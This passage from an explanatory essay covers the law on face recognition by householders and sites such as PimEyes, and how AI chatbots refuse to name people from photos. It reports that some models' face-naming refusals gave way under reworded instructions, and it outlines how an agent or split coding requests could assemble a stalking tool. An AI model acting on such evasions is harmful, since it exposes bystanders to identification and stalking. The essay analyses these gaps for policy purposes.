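Fairhurst won on harassment as well as data protection, but lost on nuisance, partly because the judge had to follow an appeal ruling that overlooking a neighbour's property is not a nuisance. The UK Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 2023, so a similar nuisance claim might do better now. According to the Law Gazette, the Daily Mail reported that Fairhurst could receive more than £100,000, but the judge left the amount to a later hearing. Saunders' *GDPR vs Ring doorbells* points out that other courts don't have to follow a County Court decision.

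### Ring's face recognition in Britain

Ring brought Familiar Faces to Britain on 18 April 2026, according to *Your Ring doorbell just unlocked a clever upgrade* (Brown, 2026). In *Introducing Familiar Faces*, Amazon promises British customers "prompts and information on obtaining explicit consent from visitors", as the law "might" require.

The duty is probably stronger than "might" implies. The legitimate interest that justified Woodard's doorbell video is not enough for face recognition, so a similar doorbell could be lawful until its owner turned on Familiar Faces. In both the EU and Britain, Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing biometric data to identify someone unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The only realistic exception for a householder is explicit consent. British law has another for preventing crime, but it requires a substantial public interest, which an alert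 such as "Mum at Front Door" would hardly serve.

Consent from the people in the library isn't enough either, because the software computes an embedding of everyone who comes close to find out who matches. In guidance from 2020, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, considered a hotel that used face recognition to spot VIPs who had agreed to it. The board concluded that this would be unlawful unless every other guest the hotel scanned had agreed too. The guidance doesn't bind British courts, but the British rule is much the same.

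So a householder whose doorbell faces the pavement would need explicit consent from each person before the software scanned them. He would also have to tell people about the camera, delete data he no longer needed and answer anyone who asked what he held about them. SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026) points out that he can ask his sister or a regular babysitter for consent, but he can't ask an unknown courier in advance. In practice he would have to leave face recognition off or make sure the camera saw only his own property.

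The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, does not seem to have said anything publicly about Familiar Faces. Its guidance on home cameras is mainly for people who film beyond their property, and it expects them to put up a sign, according to Biometric Update's *Interpretations of interpretations hope to clarify UK CCTV biometric surveillance*. The ICO's *Smart doorbells (commercial use)* mentions doorbells that identify visitors, but it is written for businesses. The regulator has also told the public that it is highly unlikely to take enforcement action against someone with a home camera, so a lawsuit from a neighbour like Fairhurst is a greater risk for a careless householder.

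Under the ICO's approach, data protection law does not cover a courier who walks up a private path if the camera records only that path. *Amazon Ring Familiar Faces is textbook example for ECD*, an article by the privacy advocate That Privacy Guy, argues that storing unidentified strangers' faces can never count as a household activity. No court seems to have ruled on this question.

The article also argues that Amazon can't use the exemption, no matter where the camera points, because it runs the feature as a business. Under EU case law, a company that helps decide why and how data is processed shares responsibility for the processing. Amazon chose to match faces on its own servers and to keep unnamed ones for 30 days, and the householder can't change either. Amazon could reply that it only handles the data on its customers' behalf, but this is less convincing because the software creates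 profiles of strangers automatically, without customers asking for them.

### The EU's ban on scraping faces

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that build or enlarge face recognition databases by "untargeted scraping of facial images" from websites or security cameras. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies to both suppliers and users of such systems.

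The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) define "untargeted" as collecting as much as possible without looking for a particular person or group. Under the guidelines, posting a picture on social media isn't consent to be in a face recognition database. Scraping without AI falls outside the ban, so a company might argue that its crawler only downloads pictures and that separate software analyses them. That argument would be weak if the company ran both as one service.

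The ban mostly does not apply to private people, because the Act exempts those who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of users. According to Freshfields, the ban also does not cover searching online for one person's face with a picture, so a PimEyes customer does not break it by running a search. A man who downloads his neighbours' photos from a club website probably does not break it either, since he has chosen a particular group. It is less clear whether the ban applies to a hobbyist who built a crawler to collect every face in his city. He might count as the system's supplier as well as its user, and the Act's exemption for open-source software does not cover banned practices.

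The ban covers creating or expanding a database, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that police could apparently keep searching one scraped earlier. This gap matters less for PimEyes, which constantly updates its index. If it stopped adding faces, the index would slowly become less useful as people aged and posted new pictures.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover, according to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*, but no authority seems to have fined anyone under this ban. The German title of Koever's 2026 article on PimEyes translates as "A ban that nobody enforces". Regulators already considered such scraping unlawful under the GDPR, so the Act mainly adds a clearer rule and a higher maximum fine, which are of little use against a company that doesn't answer letters.

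### What regulators have done about PimEyes

The Hamburg authority's five-year investigation of PimEyes ended with a letter. The authority had said as early as August 2022 that it could not enforce a decision, according to PPC Land's *noyb sues Hamburg DPA as PimEyes keeps scanning faces unhindered*. During the case, PimEyes claimed to be based in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize, and noyb says the authority apparently never checked these claims. The Polish claim mattered most because an EU regulator could easily have reached a company that was really in Poland.

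Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, who had made the complaint, sued the authority on 30 April 2026, kantorkel reports. If he wins, the authority will have to reconsider his complaint. No ruling seems to be public.

Noyb suggests that the authority could freeze PimEyes's money in Europe, order its service providers to delete data, or act against its Georgian director personally. Ordering the providers to delete data looks the most promising, because a hosting company in Frankfurt, for example, would probably obey, while PimEyes can ignore a letter sent to Dubai. This would work only if PimEyes used such a company, and PimEyes could move its data elsewhere, though moving billions of templates would take time and money.

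Other complaints have achieved no more. In May 2021 the regulator in another German state opened proceedings and warned that people could lose their anonymity (LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Gesichtserkennung* (2021)). Coulthard (2022) still described proceedings there in December 2022, but no fine seems to have followed. In Britain, Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO in 2022 that PimEyes was unlawfully processing the biometric data of millions of people. The ICO does not appear to have announced a decision.

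Hamburg's pessimism has some basis in the experience of regulators who did act against Clearview. Greece, Italy and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands added €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no EU office and has not paid, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Noyb filed the Austrian complaint to find out whether criminal law works better. It might, because managers could be arrested if they travelled to Europe.

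The ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022 and was still defending the fine four years later. Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The first argument matters because European data law can apply to a foreign company that monitors people in Europe. The law can also apply to a foreign company that offers them a service, and PimEyes openly sells subscriptions in euros.

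### Texas and its attorney general

Texas passed its biometric law in 2009, a year after Illinois. Nobody may capture a record of a person's face geometry for a commercial purpose without telling the person and getting consent, though the consent need not be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

For about 13 years, no attorney general sued under Texas's biometric privacy law. In February 2022, Ken Paxton sued Meta over the software that had suggested whom to tag in Facebook photos. Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay $1.4 billion over five years, more than twice what Facebook had paid users in Illinois. Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion in May 2025. That sum also settled claims about location tracking and private browsing, so it's unclear how much was for face and voice data. Neither company admitted wrongdoing.

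These settlements, and Ring's decision to keep Familiar Faces out of Texas, show that a law can put pressure on large companies without letting individuals sue. But such a law depends on one official's willingness to enforce it, and Washington State has never enforced its own. The settlement money also went to the state of Texas, and the people whose faces the companies had scanned received nothing directly.

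Texas amended the law, effective 1 January 2026, as part of a wider act on AI. A photo's presence online no longer counts as consent by itself, unless the person in it made it public. A face search company therefore can't treat a photo on a wedding photographer's blog as consent, but it could argue that a woman consented by posting a selfie. The amendment also exempts AI used to prevent or investigate fraud, harassment or other illegal activity. Shops with watchlists will probably try to rely on that exemption, and if courts let them, the law will protect shoppers much less than its wording on consent suggests.

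### Federal proposals in the United States

Congress has not passed a general law on private face recognition. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair business practices, as it did with Rite Aid, but it has no power over a person who scans his neighbours for personal use. In 2020 Senators Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders proposed a National Biometric Information Privacy Act, which would have required companies nationwide to get written consent and allowed people to sue. It lapsed without a vote, and no similar bill seems close to passing now.

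A federal law could also weaken some people's privacy protections. Business groups have long wanted a single national privacy law to replace the state ones. If Congress replaced the Illinois and Texas laws with weaker rules, Ring would have less reason to keep Familiar Faces switched off in those states.

### What remains for someone running free software at home

| Law | Does it cover an individual user? | Is consent necessary? | Who can enforce it? | Largest sanction |
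|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Yes, outside purely household activity | Usually explicit consent, to identify a face | Regulators and the person affected | €20 million or 4% of turnover, plus damages |
| British GDPR | Yes, outside purely household activity | Usually explicit consent, to identify a face | The ICO and the person affected | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover, plus damages |
| EU scraping ban | Not for purely personal use | Consent to each picture is not the test | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
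| Texas law | Only for a commercial purpose | Yes, after notice | The attorney general | $25,000 per violation |

Suppose a man in Leeds uses Frigate, the free home camera software, with a camera that films the street. He is almost certainly breaking the GDPR if he uses it to recognise passers-by without their explicit consent. If he turns the camera so that it sees only his own path, the ICO's approach probably exempts him, even though he still scans every courier. A courier scanned by a Ring doorbell could at least complain about Amazon, but with Frigate no company handles the data. In Texas, he could film the whole street, because the state's law applies only to commercial purposes and he has none.

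European law, unlike Illinois law, lets the courier write to a householder whom the GDPR covers and ask what data he holds about her, without suing him first. He normally has a month to reply. But she has to know whom to ask, and he may lie. Woodard lied about his cameras, and Fairhurst could prove it largely because he had shown footage to neighbours and sent her pictures of herself. A set of face embeddings on a home computer leaves no such evidence unless its owner talks about it.

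Someone who only searches photos he has downloaded is even less likely to break these laws, because he isn't filming anyone. If he uses the results to pursue a woman, English harassment law can apply whatever software he used. But she would generally have to show that he harassed her on at least two occasions, and by then he would already know her name and perhaps where she works.

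## Chatbots that refuse to name people from their faces

The law can hardly reach someone who searches for faces at home, but his software could refuse to help, and some AI companies train their chatbots to do so. If the man on the train uploads his snapshot to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asks who the woman is, it should describe her coat but decline to name her. A refusal like this, whether trained or programmed, applies to every user of a mass product at once. But it protects the woman only if the chatbot could otherwise have named her or helped him find her name.

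### Why a chatbot recognises some faces

Developers train image-reading chatbots on enormous numbers of pictures from the web and nearby text, such as captions, rather than giving them a gallery of faces to search. The model divides each picture into small squares, turns them into lists of numbers and learns to predict the text from them. OpenAI's guide for developers describes squares of 32 by 32 pixels, so a distant face may fill only one. If thousands of captions put Barack Obama's name next to the same face, training strengthens the connection between them because it helps the model predict the captions. A name and face that appear together on a single staff page have almost no effect on the model.

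OpenAI saw this pattern in GPT-4 in 2023. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at the company, said the model could identify mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* reports that it recognised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not the company's other employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* explains that the model had seen many pictures of Altman in training, and that it could identify far fewer people than PimEyes or Clearview.

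A chatbot that names someone from memory can't cite the page where it learned the name, and it normally gives no similarity score. When asked in mid-2025 about a photo of Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, the open model Mistral Small 3.2 identified Chan as Sheryl Sandberg, Zuckerberg's former colleague. The two women look nothing alike, so the model probably guessed the name from Zuckerberg's presence in the photo.

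A model that doesn't name a face may be unable to, or it may have learned to refuse. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to name Obama in a photo from his 2008 campaign, but both named him when given different instructions. Models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba named him without that change. None of the six named a much less famous man from a profile picture he had used online for years. These were only a few pictures, but they suggest that the refusals mostly hid the names of people almost anyone could recognise.

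### GPT-4 and the blind users of Be My Eyes

OpenAI first had to decide what to do about faces when it gave GPT-4 the ability to read images. In March 2023 it began a trial with Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for blind people. Users photographed whatever was in front of them, and GPT-4 described it. According to *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, the trial grew from nearly 200 people to 16,000 by September, when they were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day.

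Many blind users wanted to know what people looked like, including their relatives and themselves, but during the trial OpenAI began blurring faces and leaving them out of descriptions. Deccan Herald reports that one blind user felt he should have the same information as a sighted person. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) called the change "frustrating and disappointing" for its users. The organisation stressed that it was asking only for descriptions, and said that identifying people raised legal questions that would take longer to settle.

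Those legal questions were one reason for OpenAI's caution. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* pointed to places that require consent before a company uses biometric data. Illinois is one of them, and a company with millions of chatbot users there could face an enormous claim if a court decided that its chatbot scanned face geometry.

A week after the Be My Eyes post, OpenAI announced a compromise. It was designing the product so that GPT-4 could describe people's faces to blind users but not name the people. OpenAI said it hoped "someday" to let blind people identify others as sighted people do.

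For everyone else, OpenAI trained the model to refuse when a user asked who was in a picture, or whether two pictures showed the same person. It tested the refusals on public photos of celebrities and members of Congress, and on photos of employees, who represented less public people. The model refused more than 98% of the time, and its accuracy at naming people fell to 0%.

This was a good result for simple requests. But the system card doesn't say how many pictures OpenAI used, or how hard its testers tried to persuade the model in this test. The later success with GPT-4.1 suggests persistence would have lowered the 98% figure. That figure also includes requests about people the model couldn't have named anyway, so it doesn't show how many people the refusals protected.

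### What the companies' rules say now

Anthropic has the clearest rule. Its developer guide, *Vision*, says that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so". The rule makes no exception for famous people. The guide covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* goes further by forbidding customers to use face recognition to track people without their consent, or to build surveillance tools for that purpose. It allows consumer apps whose users have opted in, as well as journalism that doesn't serve a forbidden purpose. An app that recognizes familiar faces could have its owner's consent and still scan a courier who hasn't agreed, so whether the policy allows it depends on whose consent Anthropic requires.

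OpenAI's rules are less clear. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban face recognition databases made without the consent of the people in them, and "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces". An app for camera glasses that used an OpenAI model to name passers-by would break the second rule. The EU's similar ban covers only law enforcement, so OpenAI's terms are stricter for private users on this point.

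But none of this clearly covers a man who uploads one photo and asks who is in it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* lists ten limitations, from medical scans to counting objects, and naming people is not among them. The guide for developers doesn't mention it either, although it does say OpenAI blocks CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. ChatGPT may still refuse to name a person from their face, but users can't look up the rule as they can with Claude.

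OpenAI's closest rule is in its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. The October 2025 version prohibits models from giving out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is somewhere online, but allows them to give generally public information about public figures (OpenAI, 2025). The rule doesn't mention faces, but it seems to allow naming a senator in a news photo and not a stranger on a train.

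Google and Elon Musk's company xAI have used more general wording. Google's December 2024 rules forbade tracking people without their consent or using biometrics without legally required consent. xAI's 2025 policy forbade violating a person's privacy. Neither included a specific rule on naming people from their faces, and either company may have changed its terms since. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash readily named celebrities in 2025.

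Some makers of open-weight models advertise the ability to name people from their faces, which Anthropic withholds. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team said Qwen3-VL could "recognize everything" and listed celebrities first among its examples. Nothing in that claim about famous people suggests that the model could name the woman on the train.

Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers, and OpenAI may approve otherwise forbidden uses for law enforcement and national security. Either company could reasonably defend these exceptions by arguing that police, unlike stalkers, answer to courts.

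### How well general models compare faces

A general model can be useful for face recognition without naming anyone, because a user can upload two photos and ask whether they show the same person. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) evaluated 27 open models on this task using six standard tests. Half of the pairs showed one person and half showed two, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The table gives some of the models' accuracy figures.

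| Model | Ordinary web photos (LFW) | Photos up to 30 years apart | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11B | 50.6% | 48.2% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 79.3% | 59.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B (best general model) | 93.3% | 66.0% | 81.1% |
| Face model trained on synthetic faces | 98.3% | 90.4% | 92.8% |
| Face model trained on real faces | 99.8% | 98.3% | 97.3% |

Nine of the 27 models had average scores within half a percentage point of 50%. Larger models weren't reliably better, since the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did worse than the 7-billion-parameter one. Even the face model trained only on synthetic faces beat every general model by more than ten points.

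The best general model also did much worse on some groups than others. On a test designed to compare groups, it judged 77% of pairs of white faces correctly but only 60% of pairs of African faces, not far above guessing. The face model trained on real photos scored 99% and 98%.

Suppose an activist has portraits of 500 police officers and wants to identify one from a snapshot. On ordinary web photos, the best general model was wrong about 6.7% of the time. If its errors were evenly split between false and missed matches, it would wrongly match the snapshot to about 34 officers. He couldn't raise a threshold to remove these false matches, because the model answers only yes or no. A free ArcFace model would give him a score for every officer and far fewer false matches.

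A chatbot is too expensive for a web-sized face search. Anthropic counts a 200-by-200-pixel image as 64 tokens, the units in which it measures text and images, and charges $1 per million tokens for its Haiku 4.5 model. Even if the model agreed to compare faces, showing it a billion pictures of that size would cost about $64,000 per search. A PimEyes subscriber can pay less than two cents per search. Showing it the 500 officers' pictures would cost only about three cents, so price is no barrier with a small gallery, and a refusal could make a difference to someone who won't install software.

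The benchmark omits commercial models, because the licences on the face datasets prevented Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel from testing them, and the open models it covers are now old. Newer ones may be considerably better. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 26 open ones on 5,000 multiple-choice questions about faces, and found that all of them had a lot of room for improvement. But Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel point out that choosing among several answers is a different task from the usual one of comparing two photos, so those scores can't be compared with ArcFace's.

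Neither benchmark counts refusals. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) comes closer, with a test in which models were shown videos of celebrities and asked for the celebrities' phone numbers, home addresses and email addresses. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time, whether or not the question included the celebrity's name or occupation. The open models varied widely. Claude's result is encouraging evidence about private details, but the test doesn't measure whether a model will name a person from their face. A model can also score well by refusing every request, so the test can't show whether it would still help someone find a public office number.

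Nobody independent seems to have counted how often the main chatbots of 2026 name people or refuse to. The dataset licences make this difficult, as do OpenAI's terms, which forbid "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic's requirement that people get permission before trying to get round its safeguards. The companies could publish their own refusal rates for celebrities, locally known people and private individuals separately, with the number of pictures in each group.

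### Whether a refusal could have stopped earlier cases

A refusal can stop only someone who depends on a model that refuses. The table applies this test to the products and incidents already described.

| Case | What did the matching or naming | Role of a general model |
|---|---|---|
| FindFace, PimEyes and similar sites | Dedicated face search | None needed |
| The TikTok account that named strangers | Face recognition software | None known |
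| Frigate, Ring and Nest | Dedicated models and a household's labels | None needed |
| Rite Aid, Madison Square Garden, Foodstuffs and Facewatch | Dedicated models and watchlists | None needed |
| Capitol riot volunteers | Face software, PimEyes and people's own research | None known |
| NesherAI | The company's own software | Unknown |
| Meta's NameTag | Face models on the phone | None needed for matching |
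| I-XRAY | PimEyes | Read the results and suggested a name |
| ICE List | PimEyes and similar sites | An image generator filled in masked faces |
| The Minneapolis shooting | Unclear how the false name arose | Chatbots drew the officer's face |

No chatbot is known to have named someone from the face alone in any of these cases, so very little would have changed if chatbots had always refused to answer "who is this?"

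General models did contribute to the last three. If the language model in I-XRAY had refused, the students could presumably have used an open model instead. They could also have read the PimEyes results themselves, though not while talking to a stranger.

Refusal makes more sense in the two cases involving masks, because the models made up facial features and people treated them as evidence. If chatbots had declined to draw the man under the mask, fewer misleading pictures would have circulated after the shooting in Minneapolis. The false name might still have spread, since it may have come from somewhere else. Dominick Skinner's group could have switched to another image generator, and most names on ICE List came from LinkedIn. Still, the public would have lost very little from a refusal, because the drawing could not reveal what the mask hid.

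The table may understate the benefit of refusals, because it can't include harassment that they prevented. If OpenAI had let GPT-4 name faces in 2023, people might have used it to harass others, and nobody can count the searches that users gave up. But FindFace and PimEyes were already available, and GPT-4 couldn't recognise most of the people at risk. The most likely extra victims would have been moderately famous people, such as streamers, local politicians and pornographic actresses, who have many pictures online but no bodyguards.

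### Running a face search as an agent

Many AI models can now act as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The man on the train could ask one to upload his snapshot to his PimEyes account, open the results and write down the woman's name, employer and address. PimEyes would do the matching, so the agent would not have to recognise her, and a model trained only to refuse to name people from their faces might carry out the whole task.

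The companies' privacy rules do cover parts of what I-XRAY does. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user who wants the emails, home addresses and other details of everyone at a company, and says the model should decline to collect the private details. One of its examples of bad behaviour is an agent that goes through professional networking sites, guesses people's email addresses and looks up their homes in property records. I-XRAY does something close to this, but starts from a face instead of a company name.

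The man might instead run the search himself, paste the pages into a chatbot and ask for a summary. The Model Spec generally lets a model reorganise private information that the user has supplied, for example by turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers, but the model should not add missing information. Copying a name from a staff page would be allowed, but deciding that two pages show the same woman might not be, and the I-XRAY model did both.

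An AI agent's refusal to run a face search would not stop a man who wants to identify one woman, since he can click through the results himself in a few minutes. It would make more difference to someone with 200 faces from a dating app or a protest, who would then have to spend days searching by hand. It would also keep people who can't program from having something like I-XRAY. So an agent's refusal seems more valuable than a chatbot's refusal to name Obama, but there seems to be no public test of how often agents decline to use a face search engine.

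### Writing the matching software

A request for face recognition software is harder for a model to judge than a request to name someone in a photo. Comparing two face embeddings takes one line of code, and the same program can sort a wedding photographer's pictures or find a woman in 10,000 photos of strangers. The model usually receives the code and the user's explanation, but not the faces or any record of what the user later does with them. Refusing all such requests would turn away many harmless users, while people with harmful aims could still download Frigate or another free program.

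The purpose of some requests is clear from what they ask for. A program that downloads every profile from a dating site, indexes the faces and looks up home addresses is plainly for finding people who have not agreed to be found. Anthropic forbids building such surveillance tools. OpenAI forbids such a database, and its *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* also lists the EU's ban on databases built by untargeted scraping.

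A determined user could ask a coding assistant for the downloader, the face index and the address lookup separately, and each request would look ordinary. He would then need to know how to combine them, which an assistant willing to build the whole system could have worked out for him. The I-XRAY students kept their code private, but that would give little protection if an assistant rebuilt their system on request.

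Refusals can't offer even this much protection when users have the weights, since they can train them out of an open model.

### What refusals cost

The argument for refusing in a mass product is that it deters casual users. Someone curious about a stranger may ask the chatbot already on his phone and give up if it declines, because he doesn't know that PimEyes exists or doesn't want to pay for it. In a sample of requests from GPT-4's early testers in 2023, a fifth asked for general descriptions or explanations, with questions such as "what", "where" or "who is this?" Most of those presumably had nothing to do with stalking, but if a company answered them, its users would learn to expect names.

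Blind people lose more from a refusal than most. A sighted person can recognize a president in a news photo, but a blind person whose chatbot won't name him has to rely on a caption, if there is one. Naming him invades nobody's privacy, so the argument for equal access is much stronger here than it was for glasses that name strangers.

A chatbot that suggested names for the politicians in a box of old press photos would also save archivists and journalists hours, as long as somebody checked the names. OpenAI asked in 2023 whether its models should identify historical figures such as Alan Turing. Refusing to name such figures doesn't seem to protect anyone.

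A rule that allowed famous faces and refused private ones would remove much of this drawback, but the developer would have to decide who is famous enough. A woman in one viral video may have thousands of pictures online without having chosen public life. The model could also give a celebrity's name to an ordinary person who looks like him. And if it refused only when it recognised a private person, the user could infer from a refusal that it had recognised the face. A better design would give the same answer about everyone outside a fairly short list of people in prominent public roles.

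Such a list would give Claude's users more help than they get now, and would expose few people who don't already expect strangers to recognise them. Anthropic's blanket rule is simpler to explain and harder to argue with, which may be why the company has kept it.

### Controls on galleries, products and addresses

The man on the train needs a gallery that includes the woman. If PimEyes required a live selfie that matched the uploaded face, his search would fail whether he ran it himself, through an agent or with software that a chatbot had written. One company could make that change for all its users. A chatbot's refusal works in only one of those situations, and only if he doesn't try another chatbot. Controls on the gallery can also fail, because sites such as PimEyes can ignore foreign regulators and a ban on scraping doesn't stop someone from saving 50 photos by hand.

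A chatbot's refusal can't protect the courier at the door, because Ring's software compares his face without anyone asking a question. Product design matters more for people like him. Ring could delete his embedding as soon as it failed to match, and Meta could limit its glasses to faces that the wearer has added with permission. Both changes would protect bystanders from customers who never change the settings, but neither would affect someone who installed Frigate instead.

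The law could also make it harder for the man to get the woman's home address once he knows her name. It could require people-search sites, where I-XRAY got its addresses, to delete a person's home address on request, or forbid them to sell it without her consent, so that he could no longer buy it there. These rules would also help people whose stalkers learned their names without face recognition, such as from a colleague or a parcel label. They would not help a woman whose employer's staff page lists the office where she works, because he could wait for her outside it.
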